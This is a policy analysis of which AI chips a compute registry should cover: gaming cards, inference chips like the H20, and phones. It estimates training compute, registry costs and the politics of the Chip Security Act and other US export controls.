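Training most language models takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where tokens are the short pieces of text that the model learns from. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on its H800s, which implies a utilisation of about 33% of 16-bit peak speed, even though the H800 has slower links than the H100. A utilisation of 40% is therefore a little optimistic for a data-centre chip, but reasonable.

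A useful reference point is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus at about that level. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, the run needs:

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (7.776 million × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 3,250 H100s

The computation used in today's largest training run is harder to estimate, because developers rarely publish it. By outside estimates, training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 per year since 2010. At that rate, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, though this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

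| Hardware | Chips for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Chips for 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 1,290 | 510,000 |
| H100 | 3,250 | 1.3 million |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 6,400 | 2.6 million |
| Xeon 6980P | 7,700 | 3.1 million |
| A100 | 10,300 | 4.1 million |
| RTX 5090 | 15,300 | 6.1 million |
| H20 | 21,700 | 8.7 million |
| Phone | 800,000 | 320 million |

Every row assumes 40% utilisation, which is a high estimate for hardware with slow links or slow memory. At 20% utilisation, the smaller run would need about 31,000 gaming cards. The H20 looks worse than a gaming card here only because the formula leaves out memory and links, where the H20 is much better.

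A rich company could buy fifteen thousand gaming cards. At the RTX 5090's launch price of $2,000, they would cost about $31 million, compared with about $100 million for the 3,250 H100s at mid-2025 prices. But the gaming cards would draw about 9 megawatts, nearly four times as much power as the H100s, and would need many more servers.

The larger run, however, would take almost as many RTX 5090s as all the data-centre chips from Nvidia's last two generations that had shipped by October 2025, which Epoch AI, citing Nvidia, puts at 7 million. Finding enough dedicated AI chips is easier. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

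The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an older forecast, estimated that a network of US data centres could support training runs of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP by 2030. Even a run at the low end would take about 31 million RTX 5090s.

### A study of gaming cards in Chinese data centres

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has studied whether China could use gaming cards to get around US export controls. For IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, researchers reviewed the technical literature, interviewed experts in distributed computing, and simulated how many cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035. They ran three scenarios:

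- In the baseline, buyers import cards legally but hold back to avoid provoking tighter controls.
- In the massive investment scenario, they spend heavily and still have broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible and treats it as an upper limit.
- In the improved enforcement scenario, they have less legal access and have to get some cards through illicit trade.

A well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands of cards, or even millions, over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third of its size.

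IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. The 2025 ratio is lower than the one in the table above, where an H100 is 4.7 times as fast as an RTX 5090. At a ratio of three, a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run would take about 10,000 gaming cards.

High-end gaming cards are attractive mainly for their price. According to IAPS, one costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and offers three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. The main obstacles to using them are the driver software, the shape of the cards, and Nvidia's licence terms, which forbid using many of the cards in data centres and limit support. IAPS thinks a substantial engineering effort could overcome these problems. When IAPS wrote, Chinese workshops were already fitting cards with more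 memory or reshaping them for servers, but buyers were probably using them only for small or moderate jobs.

The study concluded that a stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computation as it expected GPT-5 to use, but not enough to keep up with the leading developers. The sizing formula supports this. A million RTX 5090s at 40% utilisation could do about 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days, which is slightly more than Grok 4's training used but only about a sixth of the largest run estimated for late 2026.

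IAPS thought that whether anyone would stockpile gaming cards depended largely on China's own AI chips, which it expected to be about as good as high-end gaming cards. It forecast that a stockpile would provide at most a fifth as much computing power as Chinese-made chips. Chinese designers later supplied at least 47% of the data-centre AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, so the incentive to stockpile gaming cards has probably weakened.

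Legal imports could weaken it further. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that the maximum permitted exports of Nvidia's H200 would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek would have as much processing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026. It would need about 1.3 million RTX 5090s to reach the same peak speed.

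The study is good evidence that gaming cards can train dangerous models, if GPT-4's scale is dangerous, but weaker evidence that a major state would use them. A developer who can't get Chinese chips or H200s would have more reason to use gaming cards. IAPS advised BIS to monitor where the cards go, but did not propose tracking every card. It also advised BIS to keep the legal distinction between data-centre and consumer chips for now, and to restrict any future gaming card that proves highly suitable for large AI jobs.

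### Could phones and home computers do it?

At the other extreme, Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, but this estimate is a claim about what existing hardware can do. Astral Codex Ten reports the estimate but doesn't give the size or length of the training run, or the share of peak speed that the devices would reach.

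Suppose the world has roughly 8 billion phones and computers, with an average peak speed of 2 trillion FLOP per second. Using 5 to 10% of them would mean 400 to 800 million devices. To complete a run of Grok 4's size in 90 days, these devices would have to average 4 to 8% of their peak speed. For the larger run of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, they would have to average 32 to 64%, which is about what data-centre chips achieve with much faster links. The 5 to 10% estimate is therefore plausible for a 2025 model but probably too low for the largest runs of late 2026.

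Even 4% would be hard. If a model with 100 billion parameters were split across 400 phones, each would hold 4 gigabytes of it. At each training step, every phone would have to send about half a gigabyte of corrections to other phones holding the same part of the model. That takes 200 seconds over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. Over 100,000 steps, this exchange alone would last 231 days. Researchers can shorten it a lot by compressing the corrections or sending them less often, but the phones would also have to pass along intermediate results for every batch of text.

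According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, and it used proper AI chips in different places. Aarne and Petrie think that training very powerful models across home computers will probably never be feasible.

Plan A does propose ways to limit consumer hardware without registering people's phones. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might cap it with tradable permits or have makers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder measure that also avoids registering phones, a small tax on consumer chips that have fast networking or can run any software. Most consumer chips might then resemble those in games consoles, which make it hard to run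 arbitrary programs.

### Inference chips can do part of the training

The distinction between training and inference chips was never very sharp. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) describes Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium as the same kind of chip, though Amazon named one for inference and the other for training. Reinforcement learning weakens the distinction further, because the model's attempts at each task during training are inference.

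Generating text uses a chip differently from ordinary training. To produce each token, the chip has to read all the parameters involved, so memory bandwidth often limits the speed. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each and produces one piece of text at a time, an H20 can generate at most about 57 tokens per second and an H100 about 48, even though the H100 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast.

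Developers normally generate many pieces of text at once, so each time the chip reads the parameters, it uses them for every piece. This makes arithmetic speed more important, and the H100 can regain its lead over the H20. IFP's *The H20 Problem* still rates the H20 as less powerful overall. But long attempts take up a lot of memory, which limits how many a chip can work on at once, and the H20 has more memory than the H100.

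This work also suits poorly connected hardware, because each group of chips can hold its own copy of the model, work independently and send back only text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which any internet connection can handle. The groups need updated copies of the model from time to time, but they don't have to exchange results at every step.

Gaming cards can do it quite well. DCNN's *Study finds consumer GPUs can cut AI inference costs* reports that four RTX 4090s produced 62 to 78% of an H100's output at around half the operating cost. io.net, which promotes the study, sells access to computing networks that include such cards, so it has an interest in the result. The speeds are still plausible, because four RTX 4090s have more combined memory bandwidth than one H100.

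If such hardware generated the attempts that a model learns from, it could take over a quarter or more of the training run's computation. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and learning from one takes about six. Generation is therefore 25% of the computation if the model learns from every attempt, and 57% if it learns from only one in four. Its share of the chips' time can be higher still if utilisation is lower during generation than during learning. With utilisation of 10% and 40% respectively (invented but not unusual figures), generation takes 57% of the time even if the model learns from every attempt.

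xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed reinforcement learning using about as much computation as the earlier stage of training. In a run like that, generation would account for roughly 12 to 29% of the total FLOP. A chip that could do nothing except inference could therefore still supply a significant part of the training, and a registry that exempted inference chips by name would miss it.

### Putting a number on "significant part"

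Jones's phrase becomes measurable once officials choose a reference run, the share of it that counts as significant, and the number of chips that one owner might plausibly gather. The lowest training speed that brings a chip into scope is then:

minimum speed per chip = share × training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × seconds)

One reasonable minimum is the speed at which 5,000 chips could do 10% of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run in 90 days, which is about 26 trillion FLOP per second per chip. That many chips is more than twice what DeepSeek used for V3 but within reach of a well-funded company. The minimum refers to the speed a chip sustains, not its advertised peak, so officials would need to test one machine of each type on a standard training job. For inference chips, the test should include generating text for reinforcement learning.

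| Hardware | Assumed utilisation | Sustained speed (trillion FLOP per second) | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 40% | 396 | Yes |
| A100 | 40% | 125 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 20% | 101 | Yes |
| H20 | 40% | 59 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 20% | 42 | Yes |
| Xeon 6980P | 5% | 21 | No |
| Phone | 1% | 0.04 | No |

The lower utilisation figures are guesses, and a different guess could change the Xeon's result. At 10% utilisation, it would sustain 42 trillion FLOP per second and be in scope. The other results are less sensitive to utilisation. The RTX 5090 is in scope at anything above about 12%, and a phone would be out of scope even at its peak speed.

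The 10% share is also a choice. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts any system with at least 1% of the leading system's performance, which makes sense for a whole cluster. A 1% share here would lower the minimum to 2.6 trillion FLOP per second and bring many ordinary laptops into scope.

Changing the reference run has a bigger effect. If "high-risk" means only the largest runs, at 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and one owner might gather 200,000 chips, the minimum rises to about 257 trillion FLOP per second. Only the H100 and B300 in the table meet that minimum, so the A100 fails. This version would suit a government that worries only about the leading developers, but it would be a poor choice for one that considers GPT-4's scale dangerous, especially since Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030.

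A fixed threshold for official performance would be simpler and cheaper to apply than a sustained-speed test, but it can misclassify chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* counts a chip as relevant to AI if it has a TPP of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4, which is just low enough to include the A100. This threshold includes the RTX 5090 but excludes the H20, even though the H20 is better connected and better at generating text than the RTX 5090. A sustained-speed test classifies the H20 correctly.

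### Ranking the borderline chips

Judged only by what they can train, the borderline chips rank as follows, starting with the strongest case for inclusion:

1. Older data-centre chips, such as the A100. They have fast links and plenty of memory, developers have already trained leading models on them, and about 10,000 could complete a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run.
2. Inference chips for data centres, including the H20. They are slower at ordinary training but well suited to the generating part of reinforcement learning. Amazon's Inferentia2 has a peak 16-bit speed of about 190 trillion FLOP per second, close to the RTX 5090's.
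3. Workstation cards, such as the RTX PRO 6000. This card has the same kind of processor as the RTX 5090 but three times the memory, and Nvidia doesn't halve its speed for training.
4. Gaming cards. Tens of thousands could train a model on GPT-4's scale, and smaller numbers could generate text for someone else's training run. They are not a practical way to match the largest runs.
5. Server processors with matrix units. Their peak speeds look impressive, but slow memory probably keeps them far below those speeds in training.
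6. Car chips, such as DRIVE Thor. Its memory bandwidth is only about 0.3 terabytes per second, roughly a third of the Xeon's, and most of these chips will spend their working lives inside vehicles.

The order of the middle three is debatable. A workstation card is better than a gaming card, but there are far fewer workstation cards, so a large untracked cluster is more likely to consist of gaming cards. The H20 would drop below workstation cards if reinforcement learning became less important, and could move to first place if developers used most of their computation to generate attempts.

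## What a wide registry costs and who would resist it

Gaming cards are in the middle of that ranking, but they sell in far greater numbers than anything above them. Adding every gaming card would roughly triple the number of chips a registry records each year, and adding phones and ordinary processors would multiply that larger number by about twenty. Recording a chip at the factory costs very little, but tracking it from owner to owner costs much more, and companies have mostly objected to tracking duties rather than to the list of chips.

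### How many new entries a year?

Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. A registry would list individual chips, so that figure has to be converted to a chip count. Each of Nvidia's newest chips counts as about 2.5 H100s, while many of Google's and Amazon's count as less than one. If the average is 1.5, the five companies shipped 3 million chips that quarter, a rate of 12 million a year. The 2026 figure is probably higher, since Google's output alone seems to have doubled by the third quarter.

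The other classes need rougher estimates:

- Market trackers such as IDC count 7 to 8 million workstations sold a year. At one card each, that is at least 7 million cards.
- Jon Peddie Research, which tracks graphics hardware, counted about 33 million desktop graphics cards in the first three quarters of 2025. That pace gives 44 million a year, or perhaps 40 million without the workstation cards in the count. Gaming laptops would add more.
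- Companies shipped about 1.25 billion smartphones and 280 million PCs in 2025. If 80% had an AI unit, that is about 1.2 billion devices.

The last column of the table applies the earlier speed test, which a chip passes if 5,000 of that chip could do a tenth of a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run in 90 days. It assumes half a million workstation cards and one gaming card in twenty would pass.

| Scope | New chips in this class | Total if the whole class counts | Total if only fast models count |
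|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre AI chips | 12 million | 12 million | 12 million |
| Plus workstation cards | 7 million | 19 million | 12.5 million |
| Plus gaming cards | 40 million | 59 million | 14.5 million |
| Plus processors and phones with AI units | 1.2 billion | 1.26 billion | 14.5 million |

Most of the growth comes from hardware that is too slow to matter. Among Nvidia's gaming cards, the RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 pass the test at 20% utilisation, and the RTX 5080 just misses. A registry that named only the top two or three models would therefore get most of the benefit of covering gaming cards, with about 2 million entries a year instead of 40 million. Shops could also apply it easily, because the model name is on the box. The result is sensitive to the utilisation figure, though, because at 24% the RTX 5080 would pass too and the number of entries would jump.

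These totals leave out hardware that people already own. If gaming cards last six years, about 240 million are in use, so registering them all would take as many entries as six years of new sales.

### Recording a chip and following it

Makers can send factory records to the registry in bulk. At a generous 1,000 characters per entry, 59 million entries take up 59 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Even 1.26 billion entries would fit on an inexpensive 2-terabyte drive. The registry would also need secure software and staff, but those would cost about the same whether makers report 12 million chips or 59 million.

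Resales are different because two parties have to report each one, and some will make mistakes. Suppose, with invented rates, that owners sell one gaming card in ten each year, which is 24 million sales. If 5% of those sales are reported with a mistake that takes an official 20 minutes to fix, the corrections would take 400,000 hours a year, the working time of about 235 people.

Data-centre chips change hands in batches. If owners hold 30 million of them and sell one in ten each year, 3 million chips move annually. In batches of 500, that is 6,000 sales. If an official spent two hours checking each sale, seven people could do all the work.

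The cost of running a registry depends more on the number of owners and how often each chip changes hands than on the number of chips. Using low-risk transfers to end tracking at the shop would remove most of the 24 million reports, but the registry would not show where the cards went next.

### Could the export-control agency run it?

In the United States, the obvious agency to run a registry is BIS, which already licenses chip exports. It has fewer than 600 staff for all its work, which also covers machine tools and chemicals. The 235 people in the example would be about 40% of its workforce.

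BIS handled 37,943 licence applications in fiscal year 2023, taking 38 days on average. By August 2025, thousands of applications were stuck, and one official described the backlog as the longest in more than 30 years. Congress then raised the agency's budget from $191 million to $235 million for fiscal 2026. That should help, but new staff take time to train, and the agency has also taken on new controls on remote access to chips. Transformer calls the agency's resources "extremely constrained".

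Comparing 24 million resales with 38,000 licences exaggerates the problem, because a licence requires a judgement about the buyer and most registry entries don't. Software could accept a correct entry without human review. BIS could probably run a registry of data-centre chips with a modest team. To handle gaming-card resales as well, it would need a call centre and would have to become a different kind of agency.

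### Lessons from controlled drugs

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares chip tracking with US rules on controlled substances such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies do much the same and must also show that they can keep the drugs secure. Plan A, the proposed US–Chinese deal, would put similar duties on chip factories, large buyers and data centres.

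Alexander argues that the drug rules have neither made the products expensive nor created a surveillance state. A month's supply of Xanax costs $14. Chip factories should be easier to regulate than drug factories, since there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. If American industries were ranked by how annoying regulation makes them to work in, he guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile to the 95th. A chip expert he consulted thought it would start from the 20th.

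The comparison works well for a registry of data-centre chips, where a few large companies do nearly all the paperwork, but it suits gaming cards badly for two reasons. First, the legal trail of a pill ends soon after the pharmacy, when the patient swallows it, while a card may have three more owners. Second, the drug rules do affect the public. By Alexander's own account, pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can read, and patients put up with missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. People accept this because they need the medicine and because addiction is a familiar danger, whereas a gamer asked to register a graphics card may see no danger.

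### Lessons from Canada's long guns

Canada tried to register goods that were already in millions of homes. Its 1995 Firearms Act required owners to register rifles and shotguns, as they already had to do with handguns. The government told Parliament that the programme would cost C$119 million and bring in C$117 million in fees, leaving taxpayers to pay C$2 million.

In 2002, the Auditor General reported that the Department of Justice now expected to spend more than C$1 billion by 2004–05 and to collect about C$140 million in fees. The department itself had concluded that the programme, which was meant to concentrate on the minority of owners who posed a high risk, had ended up regulating all owners heavily. A follow-up audit in 2006 put the net cost at C$946 million by March 2005 and found that a replacement computer system was years late and far over budget. Parliament ended long-gun registration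 in 2012.

By the second audit, the registry held about 7 million guns, fewer than the number of data-centre AI chips that makers now ship in a year. Its net cost was roughly C$135 per gun. At that rate, registering one year's sales of 40 million gaming cards would cost C$5.4 billion.

The cost of Canada's gun registry would be a bad forecast for a chip registry, because the Canadian total included licensing and screening about 2 million owners, which was a large part of the work. A chip registry wouldn't need to screen people who own graphics cards. Canadian officials also had to identify old guns from forms filled in by their owners, whereas a chipmaker can supply a clean list of serial numbers. A chip registry would probably also face less political resistance. Many Canadians saw the gun registry as a step towards taking their guns away, or as an insult to rural life, and graphics card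 owners probably have no comparable political movement.

The Canadian experience is still a fair warning about registering cards that people already own, and about official estimates. Fees were supposed to cover nearly all of the cost but covered about a seventh of it. Governments that wanted people to comply had reason to cut or waive fees, and a chip registry that depended on gamers to register their cards would face the same pressure.

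### The Chip Security Act

The best evidence on resistance to chip tracking comes from the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May 2025. A week later, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced a House version, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Act is mainly about detecting smuggled chips, but it would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported chips, which would be the start of a registry.

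Its terms changed a good deal in a year. The table compares the original US Senate bill with the text offered in the House in June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Chips and computers under 3A090, 4A090 and related entries | Similar entries, limited to data-centre products and without CPUs or network switches |
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
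| Type of mechanism | Must verify location | Location signals, inspections, company attestations or others |
| Reporting of diverted or tampered chips | Required within 180 days | Optional part of a rule due within 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Use of those mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Required within 2 years of the study | Optional |
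| Record of chips and users | Optional | Optional |

The June text also gave Commerce 210 days to report on possible mechanisms and 270 days to propose rules. A company could satisfy some versions of the requirement without new technology, for example by having a trusted American firm confirm that all its chips were accounted for.

The exclusions in the June text settle several borderline cases. The CPU exclusion removes Intel's Xeons, which 3A090 had covered more or less by accident. The exclusion for products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center" removes gaming cards and goes further than the similar note in 3A090. That note stops at a TPP of 4,800, so 3A090 covers an RTX 4090. The Act's exclusion has no ceiling, so the Act would not cover that card. Commerce would also have to keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-centre products.

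It is less clear whether the Act covers the H20. The chip falls outside 3A090, but the Act extends to "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" items and doesn't define that phrase. Commerce could argue that the H20 is similar enough to the H100 because it has the same links and more memory. Nvidia would presumably argue that it designed the H20 to be different.

### What the Act's opponents objected to

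In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the tracking rules were untested and perhaps "infeasible". It was objecting to what chipmakers would have to do, so the complaint would apply equally to a bill that covered one model of chip. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, describes a letter in which technology and chip trade associations made the same kind of argument, asking for proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The group replies that nobody can prove this without deploying the technology.

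Representative Bill Foster, the Democrat sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia privately admitted it could comply. According to his account in Newsroom America, company representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about it. Foster also has an interest in making this claim because he wants the bill to pass.

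However, Nvidia's own products make it believable. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the company had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software measures communication delays, which put a limit on how far away the chip can be. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres. The company confirmed that the tool could indicate a chip's country but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

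If Foster is right, infeasibility was not Nvidia's real objection, or at least not its main one. A company may be able to do something and still object to the cost, the liability or the effect on foreign customers. The association also represents other chipmakers, some of which may have found the mandate harder to meet than Nvidia did. Either way, leaving gaming cards out would not have resolved the complaint.

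Lawmakers did make the bill easier to accept. An August 2025 version from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) already had the one-year deadline. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the association, explains the longer deadlines. That seems likely but is hard to prove. The June text also barred Commerce from using the Act to require several things that companies and foreign buyers might fear: a remote kill switch, a feature that stops a chip working outside an approved area, and physical changes to hardware for location checks. It dropped the original bill's instructions for officials to study how to modify smuggled chips' functions and how to verify what chips were computing.

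The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to US Congress records. A unanimous vote in a divided Congress is good evidence that tracking exported AI chips can win broad support. It is weaker evidence that a short list of chips won that support, because lawmakers also extended the deadlines and softened the duties while they narrowed the coverage.

China's government, which would have to agree to any worldwide registry, also objected. In July 2026 it criticised the plan to put the Act and two other chip measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The other two measures concern sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, so Beijing was objecting to American restrictions in general. It might respond differently to a registry that China and the United States ran on equal terms, but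 nobody has tested that.

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated defence bill five days later. The bill includes the Chip Security Act and was on track to pass Congress within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. Negotiators may have changed the June definitions and deadlines.

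As of 9 December, the Act was not yet law. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the House Rules Committee was due to take up the bill that day, before a final vote in both chambers. It also mentions fears that leaders would tie the bill to a temporary budget measure, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

Passing the bill would not by itself create a registry, because the record of chips and users is optional. Rehman considers this a mistake, since such records could help verify a later treaty. The June text also authorised no extra money for the record and exempted chips inside the United States from every requirement.

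### The AI Diffusion Rule and gaming hardware

The clearest case of a company objecting to which chips a rule covered is Nvidia's response to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which extended licence requirements for advanced chips to most of the world. Nvidia said the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". The Semiconductor Industry Association made a similar point.

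This was partly true. The rule relied on 3A090, which covers the RTX 4090, and by 2025 that card had been in shops for more than two years. But exporters of gaming cards could use a notification procedure instead of getting a full licence, and the rule had an exception for small orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) says this exception would let limited amounts of computing power flow to all but arms-embargoed countries. CSIS puts the limit at about 1,700 H100-equivalents per buyer. Measured by TPP, that is roughly 5,000 RTX 4090s, more than most shops would ever order.

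Nvidia had much more at stake in data-centre chips. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, and 18 close allies had almost unlimited access. Most others were in a middle tier, where each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027 unless its companies obtained special approval. CSIS valued that allowance at roughly $1.25 billion and noted that it would cover fewer chips of each new generation, about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 GB300s. These caps would have directly limited Nvidia's largest business. Gaming cards made a better public argument because many more people own them than run data centres.

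Foreign governments' complaint was about how many chips they could have, so dropping gaming cards from the definition would not have helped them. The middle tier included Poland and the Baltic states, despite their NATO membership, as well as India, Israel and Switzerland. CSIS expected middle-tier countries to resent being kept behind deliberately, and thought some might build their own AI industries outside American control. Malaysia had the most to lose because it was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre capacity.

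BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these reasons concerned gaming hardware. The change of administration four months earlier probably mattered at least as much as any of them.

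The complaint about gaming may still have helped turn opinion against the Diffusion Rule. It would be far stronger against a wide registry that tracked every card through resale, because that would affect the people who play games on the cards, whereas the rule affected exporters.

### Privacy

Some opponents of chip tracking worry about what a government could learn about its own citizens, and others worry about what a foreign government could do through chips it helped to control.

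The first worry dominated criticism of Plan A, which some readers called "Orwellian" or a "global panopticon". Alexander thinks these are the wrong words for inspecting factories and data centres. He points out that the Trump administration had already imposed comparable duties on some chip sales in January 2026, including identity checks on customers and independent tests of chip performance, and that he had seen no outcry from Plan A's critics. This is only modest evidence that people accept such duties, because companies also gained permission to sell chips to China and few members of the public had heard of the duties.

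His defence also depends on scope. A record that Microsoft owns 100,000 H100s contains almost no information about any person, but a record that a named student owns an RTX 5090 is personal data. That data is fairly harmless unless it leaks, which could give thieves a list of addresses with a $2,000 card inside. A registry can avoid holding names by keeping only the shop's order number, though an official with the right legal powers could still get the name from the shop.

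Fear of foreign control arises even with a handful of powerful chips. In July 2025, shortly after Nvidia got permission to resume H20 sales, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. According to Fortune (2025), the regulators cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The H20 was outside 3A090, so a narrower definition would not have reassured the regulators.

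A plain ownership record doesn't require a chip to send signals to anyone, since the buyer can report its serial number. Foster told reporters that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 requiring a licence to operate an advanced graphics processor, with a check before the chip could connect. That would add one more compliance system for a few large data centres, but if the definition included gaming cards, millions of people would need the government's permission to use a computer they already owned.

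## Is a definition easier to narrow than to extend?

If a government registered gaming cards and later decided that they didn't matter, it could take them off the list. The case for a wide registry assumes that this would be easier than adding them later. That assumption combines three claims:

- Officials can delete a record more easily than they can recover one that nobody made.
- Governments find it politically easier to lift a duty than to impose one.
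- The law makes a definition easier to narrow than to extend.

US export controls are a good test because officials have been both narrowing and extending them for more than thirty years. The claim about records holds up well, but the claims about politics and law hold only in some circumstances.

### Chips sold between rules

The 2022 rule did not cover Nvidia's A800 and H800, so Nvidia could legally sell them to China for about a year, until the October 2023 rule covered them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which draws on Epoch AI's sales data, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in that time. The research firm SemiAnalysis also put shipments in the hundreds of thousands. Together these chips have about as much computing power as 155,000 H100s. If one developer had them all and ran them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, they could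 do about 4.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly what Grok 4's training took.

The 2023 rule stopped further sales quickly. It was due to take effect on 17 November, and Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then, according to Fortune (2023). On 24 October, Nvidia disclosed that the government had brought the date forward and the rule already applied. By then, Nvidia had delivered its 2023 orders.

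BIS could do much less about chips that were already in China. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* explains that the 2023 rule covers transfers within a country as well as exports. A Chinese company that sold its H800s to another Chinese company could therefore need an American licence. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, later guidance says that a new user or a new use can also trigger the requirement for chips already in a data centre. But an owner who keeps using the chips as before needs no licence. The original sales hadn't needed one either, so BIS had no licence files showing who held the chips.

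BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 also regulated new transactions but left most existing chips where they were. It confirmed that sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies need a licence even when the companies are outside China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Data-centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they had, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026).

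The H20 shows the same problem on a larger scale. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government required a licence for them in April 2025. Together they have about as much computing power as 224,000 H100s, which is more than the A800s and H800s combined.

Estimates of how many chips reached China are much more precise for legal sales than for smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's range for legal purchases is 395,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents, with the top about 1.4 times the bottom. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled computing power at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with the top more than five times the bottom. Even the legal figures are only totals, because Epoch AI works them out by dividing Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, which can't show which company has which chip.

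Officials have sometimes recovered individual machines, but only through luck or long negotiations, and neither would work for 237,000 chips. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes two cases from the 1990s. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute and went back to the United States in 1997. Russia reportedly got 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading export rules. The United States asked for them back, but after two years of talks it agreed to let Russia move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

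Deleting records is technically easy, but officials don't always do it. In January 2002, the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers. According to the official in charge, some of those computers were no longer advanced enough to need export controls. They were still on the inspection list because nobody had removed the requirement to check them.

The evidence is stronger for exports than it would be for a domestic registry, because a government can order companies on its own territory to list the chips they hold. Nvidia could also presumably still name the first buyers of the H800. The claim about records is therefore strongest for chips that cross borders or pass through several owners, and weakest for chips that stay in a large American data centre.

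### Who pushed for the changes of 2025 and 2026

The US government changed its chip controls at least six times in less than two years. The table also lists one announcement, in May 2026, that only confirmed an existing requirement:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Wider |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence to sell the H20 to China | Wider |
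| May 2025 | BIS announces that it is dropping the AI Diffusion Rule | Narrower |
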